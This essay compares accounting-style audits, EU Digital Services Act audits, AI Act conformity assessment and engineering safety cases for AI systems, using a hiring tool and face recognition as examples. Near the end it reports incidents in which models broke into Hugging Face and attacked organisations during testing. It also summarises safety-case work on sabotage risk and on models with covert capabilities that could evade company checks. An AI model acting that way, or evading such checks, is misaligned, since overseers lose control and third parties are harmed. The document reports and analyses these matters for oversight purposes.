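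Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) turned the accountants' model into a procedure in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*. All six authors were affiliated with BABL AI, a firm that sells such audits. They define a "criterion audit" as an independent external evaluation of whether an algorithmic system meets the requirements of a law or similar framework. The auditor breaks the requirements into conditions that the evidence can clearly meet or fail.

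For the hiring tool, the audit would have five steps:

1. The auditor interviews the vendor's staff, or sends them a questionnaire, to learn how the tool works and what the vendor has already tested.
2. The vendor submits documents for each criterion. The auditor can ask for more, and forms a first opinion on whether the vendor has met each one.
3. The auditor checks that the evidence is true, perhaps by reading the vendor's internal messages or watching its staff repeat a calculation.
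4. The auditor publishes a report that gives the result for each criterion, the overall outcome and a formal opinion.
5. The tool receives a certificate showing whether it passed or failed.

Lam and colleagues require more openness than ISAE 3000, which allows an accountant to write a report for a few named readers. A criterion audit needs public criteria and at least some public results. They also want auditors to have standard training and accreditation. Like the accountants, they exclude open-ended work. They do not count a risk assessment as an audit, because it produces a list of risks rather than a verdict.

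In these steps the vendor tests the tool, and the auditor examines the vendor's testing. Lam and colleagues argue that this keeps the auditor impartial, since auditors who run the tests themselves would have to judge their own work. They concede that direct testing may be a better safeguard against rubber-stamping. The auditor may also miss faults that the vendor's tests were not designed to find. For example, an auditor who watches the vendor repeat a calculation can confirm the arithmetic without learning whether it was the right calculation to make.

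In 2026 the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, took a different approach. It announced a joint offering with AIUC, a company behind a standard for AI agents. Desai describes the offering as a promising step. It combines a SOC 2 examination, in which an accountant reports on a service company's controls over matters such as security, with certification to the AIUC-1 standard, which involves technical tests of the agents every quarter. The accountant does familiar work while specialists test the AI. A customer still has to read the two results separately, because good controls at the company do not prove that its agent behaves well.

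### The audits in the Digital Services Act

ICAEW's *What is AI assurance in practice?* (2025) reports that Mark Cankett, a Deloitte partner who works on AI assurance, told accountants that year that the profession could reuse and develop a huge amount of what it had already built. Deloitte is one of the firms that audit platforms under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online services, and those audits are a practical test of his claim.

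The DSA puts extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Under Article 37, each must have an independent auditor assess at least once a year whether it has met its duties under the Act. The company chooses and pays the auditor.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the detailed rules. It requires auditors to reach every conclusion with reasonable assurance, which it defines as a "high but not absolute level". The European Commission explained that it wanted the greatest possible rigour and depth.

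The regulation also adopts the accountants' three risks. Before choosing methods, the auditor has to estimate, for each duty, how likely the platform is to break it, how likely the platform's controls are to miss an error, and how likely the audit is to miss it too. A video service popular with children would need closer auditing of child safety than a map service.

For each duty, the auditor's conclusion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". The comments may suggest improvements but must not cast doubt on compliance. The auditor then gives an overall opinion, which is negative if any conclusion is negative. An auditor who cannot reach a conclusion with reasonable assurance has to explain why.

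The DSA gives auditors access that British assurance firms can only request. The platform must let auditors see data, documents, computer systems and test environments, must make its staff available, and may not influence the auditors' choice of methods. An auditor who lacks a skill, such as testing algorithms, can bring in subcontractors or share the work with another firm.

The criteria are less independent, because the platform tells the auditor which benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance, and the auditor has to base the audit criteria on that information. If the platform meets its own benchmark but the auditor thinks the benchmark is poor, the auditor gives a positive conclusion with comments under the regulation. A platform that sets itself an easy benchmark may therefore pass with comments when it would have failed a stricter outside standard.

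### How the audits reach algorithms

Several DSA duties concern recommender systems, the software that decides which posts or videos each user sees. A platform must explain the main factors behind its recommendations and offer a version that does not rely on profiling the user. It may not target advertisements using sensitive data such as a person's health or political opinions. It must also assess and reduce the "systemic risks" from its service and algorithms, such as harm to children or elections.

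The auditor must test the platform's internal controls for each duty and analyse whether the platform complied. Tests of the algorithm itself are compulsory only if the auditor has reasonable doubts or considers them necessary. The regulation allows auditors to experiment in a simulated environment, collect data from the live service or try to make the system fail. For chat functions built on large language models, the auditor should first look at the platform's controls and then choose tests according to how strong those controls are.

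### What the auditors concluded

EY, Deloitte and KPMG, three of the "Big Four" accountancy firms, carried out 17 of the 19 audits published in late 2024. Every report except Wikipedia's contained negative conclusions, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. In the second round, a year later, 19 services received negative opinions, the pornography site Stripchat received a positive one, and Snapchat received a positive one with comments. Temu and XNXX.com had not published their reports.

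One failed duty is enough for a negative opinion, so these results look worse than they are. Most conclusions on individual duties were favourable. KPMG's *2024/2025 Digital Services Act Audit Report Analysis* (2026) found that positive conclusions rose from 72% in the first year to 79% in the second, while negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. The rest were positive with comments. These three shares add up to 100%, so they seem to leave out duties on which the auditor gave no conclusion.

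Two platforms that both receive a positive audit result may not have passed the same test. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), by the DSA Observatory, a research group at the University of Amsterdam, drew attention to compliance benchmarks that the platforms had defined themselves. The DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared eight platforms popular with influencers. All eight received a positive result on their duty to let users declare commercial content, although the auditors interpreted that duty differently and were not equally rigorous.

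*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examines four first-round audit reports: EY's on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG's on TikTok. It compares how the auditors checked compliance with duties that depend on algorithms.

| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how recommendations work | Compared the recommendations before and after changing the settings | Checked that the settings existed and were easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence about all the changes to the system during the year |
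| Protect minors, including from advertising based on profiling | Confirmed that YouTube told minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no figures | Took users' stated ages as sufficient | Gave no opinion on the general duty to protect minors, because the Commission was investigating |
| Do not target advertisements using sensitive data | Found that advertisers could not select such categories | Relied on contracts that made advertisers responsible for their data | Tested whether the system blocked advertisements with forbidden keywords |

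None of the three checks on advertising would reveal whether an advertiser could reach the same people indirectly. A company that cannot select "people with diabetes" might still reach them by selecting people interested in sugar-free recipes.

TikTok received negative conclusions where KPMG admitted that its evidence was limited, while YouTube passed on the basis of claims that included no statistics. An auditor who is candid about gaps can make a client look worse than a less candid auditor would. Giving a negative conclusion because evidence is limited also seems inconsistent with the regulation, under which a negative conclusion means that the auditor is reasonably sure the platform broke the rule. When evidence is missing, the auditor should instead explain why it could not reach a conclusion.

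Solarova and colleagues read only the public versions of the reports. The confidential annexes may describe better tests, and EY may have had figures for YouTube that it did not publish. But readers outside the Commission have only the public versions, which are also hard to read. When the third round appeared at the end of 2026, Scott and Jahangir (2026) called the documents "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand" in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, and built a library that people can search with an AI assistant.

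### Auditors and the Commission on the same duty

The Commission enforces the DSA against the largest platforms and makes its own findings. According to Scott (2026), in *EU's Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise*, its fines now total €870 million, including €550 million for AliExpress. The obvious way to check the auditors would be to count how often they agreed with the Commission on the duties both had judged.

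*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviews all 19 first-round audit reports and finds that most conclusions on systemic risk were positive, with or without comments. Auditors issued disclaimers for four platforms, AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, because the European Commission was already investigating them. The disclaimers followed guidance from the European Contact Group, a coalition of audit firms that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO.

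The firms justify these disclaimers by saying that the Commission may hold important evidence they have not seen. Albert suspects that they also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. Their stated reason has some force, but auditors never see all the evidence, and the regulation requires high confidence, not certainty. Auditors also have extensive rights to the platform's own records, which should often be enough to judge whether it carried out a proper risk assessment. The legal scholar Daniel Holznagel has questioned whether the law allows these disclaimers.

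X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, ignored the guidance. The Commission had opened proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over its management of systemic risks, but FTI still reached conclusions on those duties in 2024 and found that X had broken some of them. X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, content moderation and advertising affected the risks. It said it had separately assessed the risks from its use of data, but could not produce that assessment. It also treated its policy of leaving borderline posts up while showing them to fewer people purely as a safeguard, and did not consider whether the policy might also create risks.

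X declined to follow FTI's recommendations, citing the Commission's investigation and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. It then replaced FTI with BDO, which gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. The second report (X, 2025) covers 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025, so the two auditors examined different years. But their results differed more because they had different policies on investigations than because X had changed. The switch will also have slightly improved the industry's figures, because a negative conclusion that becomes a disclaimer is no longer counted.

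In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking transparency duties, but it had not yet decided whether X had broken the duties on systemic risk. FTI had therefore given a clear answer more than a year before the regulator, and its answer was consistent with the Commission's suspicions. The case shows that an auditor can reach a useful conclusion while an investigation is open, though it does not establish that FTI was right.

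The Commission has also looked at how well platforms' procedures work for the people who use them. SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) describes the Commission's preliminary view, reached that year, that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok may have put burdensome procedures in the way of researchers who wanted public data. Researchers often ended up with partial or unreliable data. EY's check of the recommendation settings on Facebook and Instagram concerned a different duty. It established that the settings existed and were easy to find, but not how much they change what a user sees.

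### How far the methods carry over

FTI's audit supports part of Cankett's claim. Checking whether a platform carried out the required risk assessments and kept the documents is close to what accountants have always done, and a missing document is as valid a finding at a social network as at a bank.

The methods work less well on the algorithm's behaviour. Accountants save effort by relying on controls. If a company has a sound procedure for approving payments and nobody has changed it, a test in March is good evidence about June. Solarova and colleagues point out that developers keep adjusting a recommender system and retraining it on new data, so an earlier test may reveal little about its current behaviour. KPMG had this problem at TikTok, where it could not get evidence about every change during the year. Quarterly retesting, as in the AICPA and AIUC offering, would reduce the time between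 tests, but the system could still change in between.

A platform's own account of its algorithm can also be wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite research that found TikTok explained 34% of the videos it showed to some test accounts as "You commented on similar videos", although those accounts had never commented. An auditor who checked only whether TikTok gave users an explanation would have passed the platform.

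Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors should create simulated users, vary their age or behaviour, and record what the platform shows them. This is their own field of research, so they have an interest in promoting it. But auditors could adopt the method without a new law, because the DSA regulation already allows tests on live services, and ISAE 3000 lets accountants repeat a procedure themselves when they doubt the client's version. The weak tests in the first round were therefore mostly the auditors' choice.

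Better tests would not supply the criteria that DSA auditors lack. Financial auditors compare a company's accounts with detailed rules that other people wrote. DSA auditors have to decide whether a platform's measures against a risk to elections are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", with few agreed ways to assess any of these qualities. Albert found that they mostly avoided making this judgement. For example, platforms must assess the risks of a major new feature before they launch it. Three auditors advised their clients to write clearer policies on when to do so, but none said whether a particular launch should have had an assessment.

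The auditors cited ISAE 3000 in the first-round reports, which implied that their criteria were suitable and therefore neutral. A benchmark chosen by the company under audit seems unlikely to be neutral unless the auditor has checked it against something independent.

Under ISAE 3000, accountants can hire outside experts who understand algorithms, but they remain responsible for the conclusion. They have to evaluate an expert's competence and objectivity, and understand the expert's field well enough to use the work. The IAASB (2026) has amended the rules on outside experts for engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

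ChatGPT will be an early test of these audits. The Commission has designated it a very large online search engine, and OpenAI has until the end of December 2026 to comply with the extra duties, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. Under the regulation's timetable, the first audit report on ChatGPT should be complete around the end of 2027. The auditor will start from benchmarks that OpenAI provides and will have to conclude, with reasonable assurance, whether OpenAI has properly assessed and reduced the chatbot's systemic risks.

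## The EU AI Act: conformity assessment, with audit in a small part

ChatGPT also falls under the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law in which audits play a much smaller part. For "high-risk" AI systems, the Act uses the method EU law already applied to toys, lifts and medical devices. Before selling a product, the manufacturer must show that it meets the legal requirements and put a CE mark on it to declare this. Public authorities then monitor the market and can order unsafe products off it.

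The Act calls the first step conformity assessment. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach to the New Legislative Framework, a template for product laws that the EU adopted in 2008. When a product needs an outside check, a private body usually does it, and each country's public accreditation body supervises these private bodies. The European Commission chose this template partly so that makers of products containing AI would not have to go through two separate assessments.

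A system can be high-risk for two reasons. It may be a product, or part of one, that EU law already requires a third party to assess because of its dangers. Or it may have a use listed in the Act's Annex III, such as identifying people by their faces, marking exams, deciding who gets a loan or choosing whom to hire. Under the Act, the vendor of a hiring tool is a "provider" and the employer using it is a "deployer".

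### Where the two words appear

The Act defines conformity assessment, CE marking and dozens of other terms, but not audit or assurance. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, therefore used the British government's definition of assurance to explain the Act's checks to its members.

Article 17 requires a provider's quality management system to cover "quality assurance". "Assurance" here has its manufacturing sense, a company's own routines for keeping its work up to standard, rather than its accounting sense.

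In Annex VII, "periodic audits" are follow-up checks. After an outside body has approved a provider's quality system, it carries out these audits to make sure that the provider still follows the system. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, added another use of the term. It allows the AI Office, the part of the Commission that deals with general-purpose AI, to appoint "independent external experts and auditors" to help it monitor the systems it supervises. These auditors would work for the regulator, whereas an Annex VII audit report goes to the provider.

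Many people use "audit" more loosely when they discuss the Act. Compact's *AI Assurance strategies for black box models*, an article for auditors, treats an audit of an AI system and a conformity assessment as the same thing. Verma and colleagues write that high-risk systems, including those used in hiring and education, undergo external audits. The Act does not require external audits for hiring or education systems. The vendor of a hiring tool assesses the tool itself, so an employer would be wrong to take the CE mark as proof of an audit.

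### Which systems need an outside assessor

EU countries designate outside assessors, called "notified bodies", to carry out conformity assessments. The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out when a provider needs a notified body, and the 2026 amendments changed the part about products.

| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Tools for hiring, education, credit, critical infrastructure, courts, and police or border work other than biometrics | The provider |
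| Biometric systems that follow official standards in full | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Other biometric systems | A notified body |
| AI in toys, lifts or medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires, which may be the manufacturer |
| AI in cars, aircraft or machinery | Nobody under the AI Act, since the law on that product applies instead |

AI in toys, lifts and medical devices is high-risk only if the product must undergo third-party assessment, yet the manufacturer may still be able to assess the product itself, because some product laws let it skip the outside assessor if it follows official standards. The amendments confirm that adding high-risk AI does not remove this option, provided that the manufacturer also follows standards covering all the AI requirements.

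Jacobs and colleagues object that this approach classifies products by their traditional hazards. Lawmakers decided which products needed outside assessment before they considered AI, so a product with few such hazards may escape the high-risk class even if its AI creates new ones. All four authors work for Germany's accreditation body, which would probably have more work if more products needed outside assessment, but the problem they describe follows from the wording of the Act.

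### The hiring tool under internal control

The vendor first decides whether its tool is high-risk. A tool with a use that the Act lists as high-risk can be exempt from this classification if it does not materially influence decisions, for example because it only carries out a narrow procedural task. A tool that ranks job candidates would not be exempt if recruiters rely on the ranking. A vendor that claims the exemption must register the tool and record its reasons, which the authorities can ask to see.

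The tool then has to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The vendor must manage risks, use suitable data, keep technical documents and logs, give employers instructions, make human oversight possible, and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and security. The vendor also needs a quality management system.

Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*, a copy of the legal text, lists three checks that the vendor makes:

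1. It verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17.
2. It examines its technical documents to judge whether the tool meets the requirements.
3. It verifies that the way it designed the tool, and the way it monitors the tool after sale, match those documents.

The second check matters most to applicants. Suppose the vendor tested the tool only on applications for office jobs and now sells it to hospitals. If the documents describe the testing accurately, the third check raises no problem. But under internal control, the vendor itself decides whether tests on applications for office jobs are good enough evidence for hiring nurses.

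The vendor must look for and correct biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. The 2026 amendments restate when it may use sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity, for this purpose. It may use such data only if other data, including synthetic data, would not work, and it must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias. But the Act sets no minimum ratio between the selection rates of two groups, so the vendor also decides how large a gap is acceptable.

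If the vendor is satisfied, it signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark and registers the tool in an EU database. Under the definition reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the CE mark is the provider's own indication of conformity, though it looks like a certificate. If a notified body took part, its identification number follows the mark, so a careful buyer can see whether an outsider was involved.

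The vendor has to repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that it did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the tool's compliance or alters its purpose. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the vendor set out in advance do not count as substantial modifications. For example, if the vendor documents a plan to retrain the tool every month on recent hires, the monthly versions need no new assessment as long as they stay within the plan.

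### Face recognition under a notified body

Another company sells software that searches a stadium's camera footage for banned fans by comparing faces in the crowd with a set of photographs. If the law allows this use at all, the software is a remote biometric identification system, because it identifies people at a distance, without their active involvement, from a reference database. Software that unlocks a phone when it recognises the owner is not such a system, because it only confirms that one person is who they claim to be.

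Unless the company follows official standards in full, it has to apply to a notified body. It can choose any body designated for this type of system, but must declare that it has not made the same application to another. The European Commission's *Annex VII* describes the next steps.

The notified body assesses the company's quality management system against Article 17 and examines the technical documents for the software. Where relevant, it gets full access to the data the company used for training and testing. It can ask for more evidence or tests, and if it is not satisfied with the company's tests, it must run its own.

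The notified body can get access to the trained model only after it has exhausted every other reasonable way of verifying conformity and made a reasoned request. It might therefore approve face recognition software without examining the model directly, although it would have seen the data and the test results.

If the system meets the requirements, the notified body issues a certificate, which may include conditions. Otherwise, the body must refuse and give detailed reasons. If the problem is the training data, the company must retrain the system before applying again.

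The periodic audits that follow mainly examine the company's quality system. The auditor may run further tests on the software but does not have to. The company must also tell the notified body about any planned change that could affect compliance, and the body decides whether the change needs a new assessment. This requirement could prevent the gaps in evidence that KPMG found at TikTok, but only if the company recognises which changes matter and reports them.

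If the software is for the police or for immigration or asylum authorities, a public market surveillance authority assesses it instead of the private notified body.

For most systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model, the 2026 amendments also made the Commission responsible for any third-party assessment the Act requires. The Commission must delegate the work to a notified body, which acts on its behalf, and it can end the delegation at once if the body does the work badly. The provider still pays the body directly.

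### Standards that decide the route

The Act's requirements are general. For instance, a provider must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act gives no figure. Harmonised standards are supposed to add the detail. European standards organisations write them at the Commission's request, and they take effect under the Act once the Commission publishes a reference to them in the EU's Official Journal.

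A provider that follows a harmonised standard gains a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. Anyone who disagrees has to show that it does not. Following the standards is voluntary, but a provider that does not follow them has to prove by other means that its system complies.

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025) is a draft standard for the quality management system that Article 17 requires. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give a presumption of conformity with the Act, because that standard was not written for the Act and is not one of its harmonised standards.

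The standards are late. In July 2026 the European Union gave the delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, has issued a guide to conformity assessment to help companies in the meantime, but it is not legally binding.

For biometric systems, the delay leads to more outside assessment. Until harmonised standards or equivalent Commission specifications exist, every provider of such a system has to use a notified body. Once they exist, a provider that follows them in full can assess its own system. The stadium software could then go on sale without outside assessment, even though an earlier version needed a certificate.

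That gives the people who write the standards a lot of influence. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* warns that large companies can dominate the process, because the Act's consultation of other groups is not binding. Still, a shared standard is harder for one company to skew in its favor than the benchmarks each platform supplies for its own DSA audit.

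### Dates and notified bodies after the 2026 amendments

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. Under the amendments, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, including hiring and biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. There is therefore no record yet of how well either route works for AI.

Systems already on sale when the rules start will be exempt until their design changes significantly, as will later copies of the same type and model. A vendor that launches its hiring tool in November 2027 could keep selling it to new employers without a conformity assessment, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Few AI companies will want to keep a design unchanged for long. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

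It is unclear how many notified bodies EU countries have designated under the Act. The European Union acknowledged in the amendments that countries had been slow to set up their conformity assessment systems, and made several changes to speed up designation. For example, a body that already assesses medical devices can apply once under both laws where the medical device rules provide for a single application. Such bodies may also start assessing the AI in those products before they are designated under the Act, if their existing designation included checks on independence and competence. They must apply for the new designation by 28 January 2028.

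The amendments introduced codes that define what each body may assess. Some codes cover the use, such as remote biometric identification, and others cover the technology, such as machine learning on images or "agentic AI". Countries use them to match each body's designation to its expertise, since experience with medical devices does not qualify a body to assess stadium cameras.

### What authorities can do after sale

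Each EU country has market surveillance authorities to enforce the rules. They can demand a provider's documents, inspect its premises, test its system, and order it to correct, withdraw or recall the system. The AI Office enforces the rules for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The AI Office's first source of information on ChatGPT will be the risk assessment and audit that the Digital Services Act requires.

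Under the amendments, AI Office officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. They can order a company to give access to its AI system and explain it. A company that refuses may have to pay up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. The AI Office can also accept a company's promises to improve and make them legally binding, and it must publish its decisions.

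For most provider duties, the maximum fine for a breach is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. The maximum for giving authorities misleading information is €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

The rejected applicant also has some rights. The employer must tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system, and an applicant can ask for an explanation of the tool's role in the decision. An applicant who thinks the tool breaks the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority, which must take the complaint into account but does not have to investigate. Equality bodies can obtain the vendor's documents through the same authority if they need them for their work. In Bovens's terms, the authority is a forum that can question the vendor and impose consequences, even though no auditor was involved.

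### The case for self-assessment, and the objection

Unlike Britain's voluntary roadmap, the AI Act makes assessment compulsory. Every provider of a high-risk system must complete the assessment before selling the system, and a named company signs for the result. An inspector can then start from the assessment documents. If they describe a test that never took place, the inspector can act on that without proving that the system harmed anyone.

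Requiring an outside assessor for every hiring tool and exam-marking system would also take far more notified bodies than Europe is likely to have by 2027. Bodies without the right expertise might approve poor systems, while good systems waited in a queue. Outside assessment can also fail, as when a certifier approved the quality system of a company filling breast implants with industrial silicone. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the EU for entrusting assessments to private bodies under contract to the companies they assess. A public authority that inspects a system after sale does not depend on the provider for future contracts.

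The main objection is that no outsider will examine most high-risk systems before they affect people. Smuha and Yeung argue in *The European Union's AI Act* that the Act may protect fundamental rights much less than it promises, because it leaves critical regulatory tasks to providers without adequate oversight. The Weizenbaum Institute acknowledges that self-assessment reduces the burden on companies but sees a risk of weaker oversight and less transparency.

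Supporters can point out that Article 43 lets the Commission extend the notified-body procedure to hiring tools and the other self-assessed uses without a new law, although Parliament or the EU's governments can block the change. The Commission has to consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies. On this view, the EU can start with self-assessment and tighten the rules as evidence comes in.

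That evidence would be hard to get. When a faulty lift injures people, somebody reports it, but an applicant whom a biased tool ranks too low receives the same rejection as other unsuccessful applicants. An explanation of one applicant's result will not reveal a difference between groups. To find one, an authority would have to test the tool or compare the results of many applicants without waiting for a complaint. The Act gives it the power to do so but sets no minimum number of tests. The reply to the objection therefore depends on the authorities' budgets and technical staff. For tools like this one, a modest programme of random testing after sale might find more than a notified body's review of the documents before sale.

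### General-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies build products on. These models need no conformity assessment, notified body or CE mark. Developers of the most powerful ones must evaluate them, reduce "systemic risks" such as large-scale cyberattacks, keep them secure and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations belongs to this group.

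The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. Signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agree to test their most powerful models, to have qualified independent evaluators test them too, and to send the evaluators' reports to the AI Office.

A developer does not need an outside evaluator if its model is similar to one it has already shown to be safe, or if it searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. In either case, it must explain to the AI Office why it is exempt. The developer chooses the evaluator, and a bad result does not automatically stop a release. Even so, the report goes to a regulator that can act on it, a step that neither the British roadmap nor an Annex VII audit guarantees.

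The Code also uses terms from accounting. A signatory must make someone responsible for "systemic risk assurance", which means giving the board an independent view of whether the company's risk management is adequate. An internal audit team, or something equivalent, supports that person. The Code separates this audit of the company's processes from the evaluators' tests of the model.

Developers may rely on the Code to show compliance, but signing it does not create a presumption of conformity. The European Union stressed in the 2026 amendments that such codes have limited legal effect. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, restrict the model's sale, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

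The Commission may soon use some of these powers. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic reported that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or January. Officially, it has only asked for information and is assessing the replies.

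The companies may have a defence, because the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and the breaches happened during tests. When *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported on the inquiry in October, lawyers were already disputing whether the Act covers the breaches. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the breaches could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

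The text can be read either way. The exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", and the models attacked real organisations. But neither company meant its test to leave the laboratory, and an accident does not obviously turn a laboratory test into a real-world one. The exemption also ends once a model is on the market, so whether it applies may differ from model to model. If the exemption does cover these tests, the Commission could punish a developer for selling a dangerous model but would have little power over what the model does while the developer is still testing it.

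## The engineering position: assurance is a reasoned case that a system is safe

Under the AI Act, a hiring vendor does not have to convince anyone that its evidence is good enough before it sells its tool. Britain requires more of companies that run oil platforms. In 1988 an explosion and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended that every offshore operator write a safety case, a document that explains what could go wrong on its own installation and why its precautions are good enough. The regulator now has to accept the safety case before the installation can operate.

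A safety case is one kind of assurance case, and engineers in this tradition use "assurance" to mean the reasons given in such a case. The people who build or run the system write the case because they know the system best. In a separate audit, someone independent checks whether the case is sound.

### Grounds for confidence

Engineers take their definition of assurance from the ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 family of international standards, whose 2019 vocabulary describes it as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim is or will be true. Accountants use the word for the confidence itself, but engineers use it for the grounds, which can exist before any outsider has looked at them.

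The current edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), treats claims, arguments and evidence as the essential concepts. The fourth part of the series gives guidance on both "achieving the claim and showing the achievement". Engineering assurance therefore includes making a system safe, which an accountant would have to leave to the client.

An earlier edition of the ISO/IEC standard's part on assurance cases specified what a case must contain and how to arrange it, but did not set requirements for the quality of the contents. A vendor could therefore produce a compliant assurance case with weak evidence and bad reasoning, as long as it included every component.

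### A short case for the hiring tool

Suppose the vendor wants to sell its ranking tool to a hospital. The vendor starts with the top-level claim that when this hospital uses version 4 of the tool to shortlist nurses, qualified applicants are very unlikely to miss an interview because of their sex, age or ethnicity. The claim specifies the version, the employer and the job because, according to ISO/IEC/IEEE, the context of a case sets the bounds of its claims. The vendor might need a different case for the same tool at a bank.

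Nobody can test a claim that broad directly, so the vendor divides it into three smaller ones.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | A doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool gives equally qualified nurses similar scores | 10,000 pairs of applications that differ only in name or date of birth | The tool has no other way to pick up ethnicity or age | It may infer ethnicity from the country where a nurse trained |
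| Recruiters catch most of the bad rankings that remain | A trial in which recruiters spotted nine out of ten errors that the vendor had planted | Recruiters read as carefully on an ordinary day | They knew they were taking part in a trial |
| The hospital would soon notice if the tool got worse | A monthly comparison of selection rates, with a rule for suspending the tool | Enough nurses apply each month for a gap to show | With 20 applicants a month, chance could hide a large gap |

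The argument is the reasoning that connects these sub-claims to the top-level claim. Few nurses should lose an interview unfairly if the tool seldom misjudges people, recruiters correct most of its mistakes, and the hospital quickly notices any decline in the tool's performance.

Even if all the evidence in the table is sound, the conclusion does not follow, because recruiters read only the applications near the top of the ranking. They may be excellent at spotting a weak candidate in third place, but they will never see the strong candidate in 400th place, whom the case is supposed to protect.

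Safety engineers call this kind of doubt a "defeater". The vendor can deal with it by collecting more evidence, narrowing the top-level claim, or changing how the hospital uses the tool, for instance by having recruiters read a random sample of low-ranked applications. If none of this works, the vendor should record the doubt as unresolved so that the hospital can decide whether to accept the risk.

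Small doubts also add up. If the vendor is 95% sure of each of three sub-claims, the chance that all three are true could be as low as 85%. With ten sub-claims it could be as low as 50%. Neither figure includes the chance that the argument connecting them is wrong, as it was here.

An auditor would check that the recruiter trial took place and that the invented applications resembled real ones, then examine the argument and look for doubts the vendor had missed. This is more open-ended than Lam and colleagues' criterion audit, in which an auditor could confirm that the vendor had tested human oversight without asking which applications the humans read.

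### Safety cases for frontier models

The simplest case for releasing an AI model is that it is not capable of the harm in question. In 2024 researchers at Britain's AISI and their co-authors published a template for making this argument about cyberattacks. The developer lists the ways a model might help an attacker, picks tasks to represent each one, and shows that the model fails at them.

Developers can no longer use this argument once a model passes the tests, so AISI has also looked for arguments that would work for more capable systems. In 2025, Marie Buhl and three colleagues at AISI sketched a case for letting an AI system do safety research inside the company that built it. The developer would train the system through debate, in which copies of a model argue against each other and a judge rewards the winner. The case depends on four claims: that the system has become good at debating,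 that being good at debating means being mostly honest, that the system will stay honest in use, and that the work can tolerate a few errors. They called it a sketch because nobody can yet support all four claims, and they listed the research still needed.

In 2025, Google DeepMind committed to reviewing a safety case before it releases a model that has reached one of its thresholds for dangerous capability. Anthropic has published the fullest attempts at such a case. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for obligations the company might later have under its own safety policy. They concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe.

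By August 2026 Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. The estimate covered an unreleased model as well as those on sale.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out the argument in eight main claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to misbehave without the company's checks detecting it. Much of the rest depends on this claim. Anthropic saw no severe misalignment in its models and took that as a sign that there was none, which is reasonable only if the checks would have detected it.

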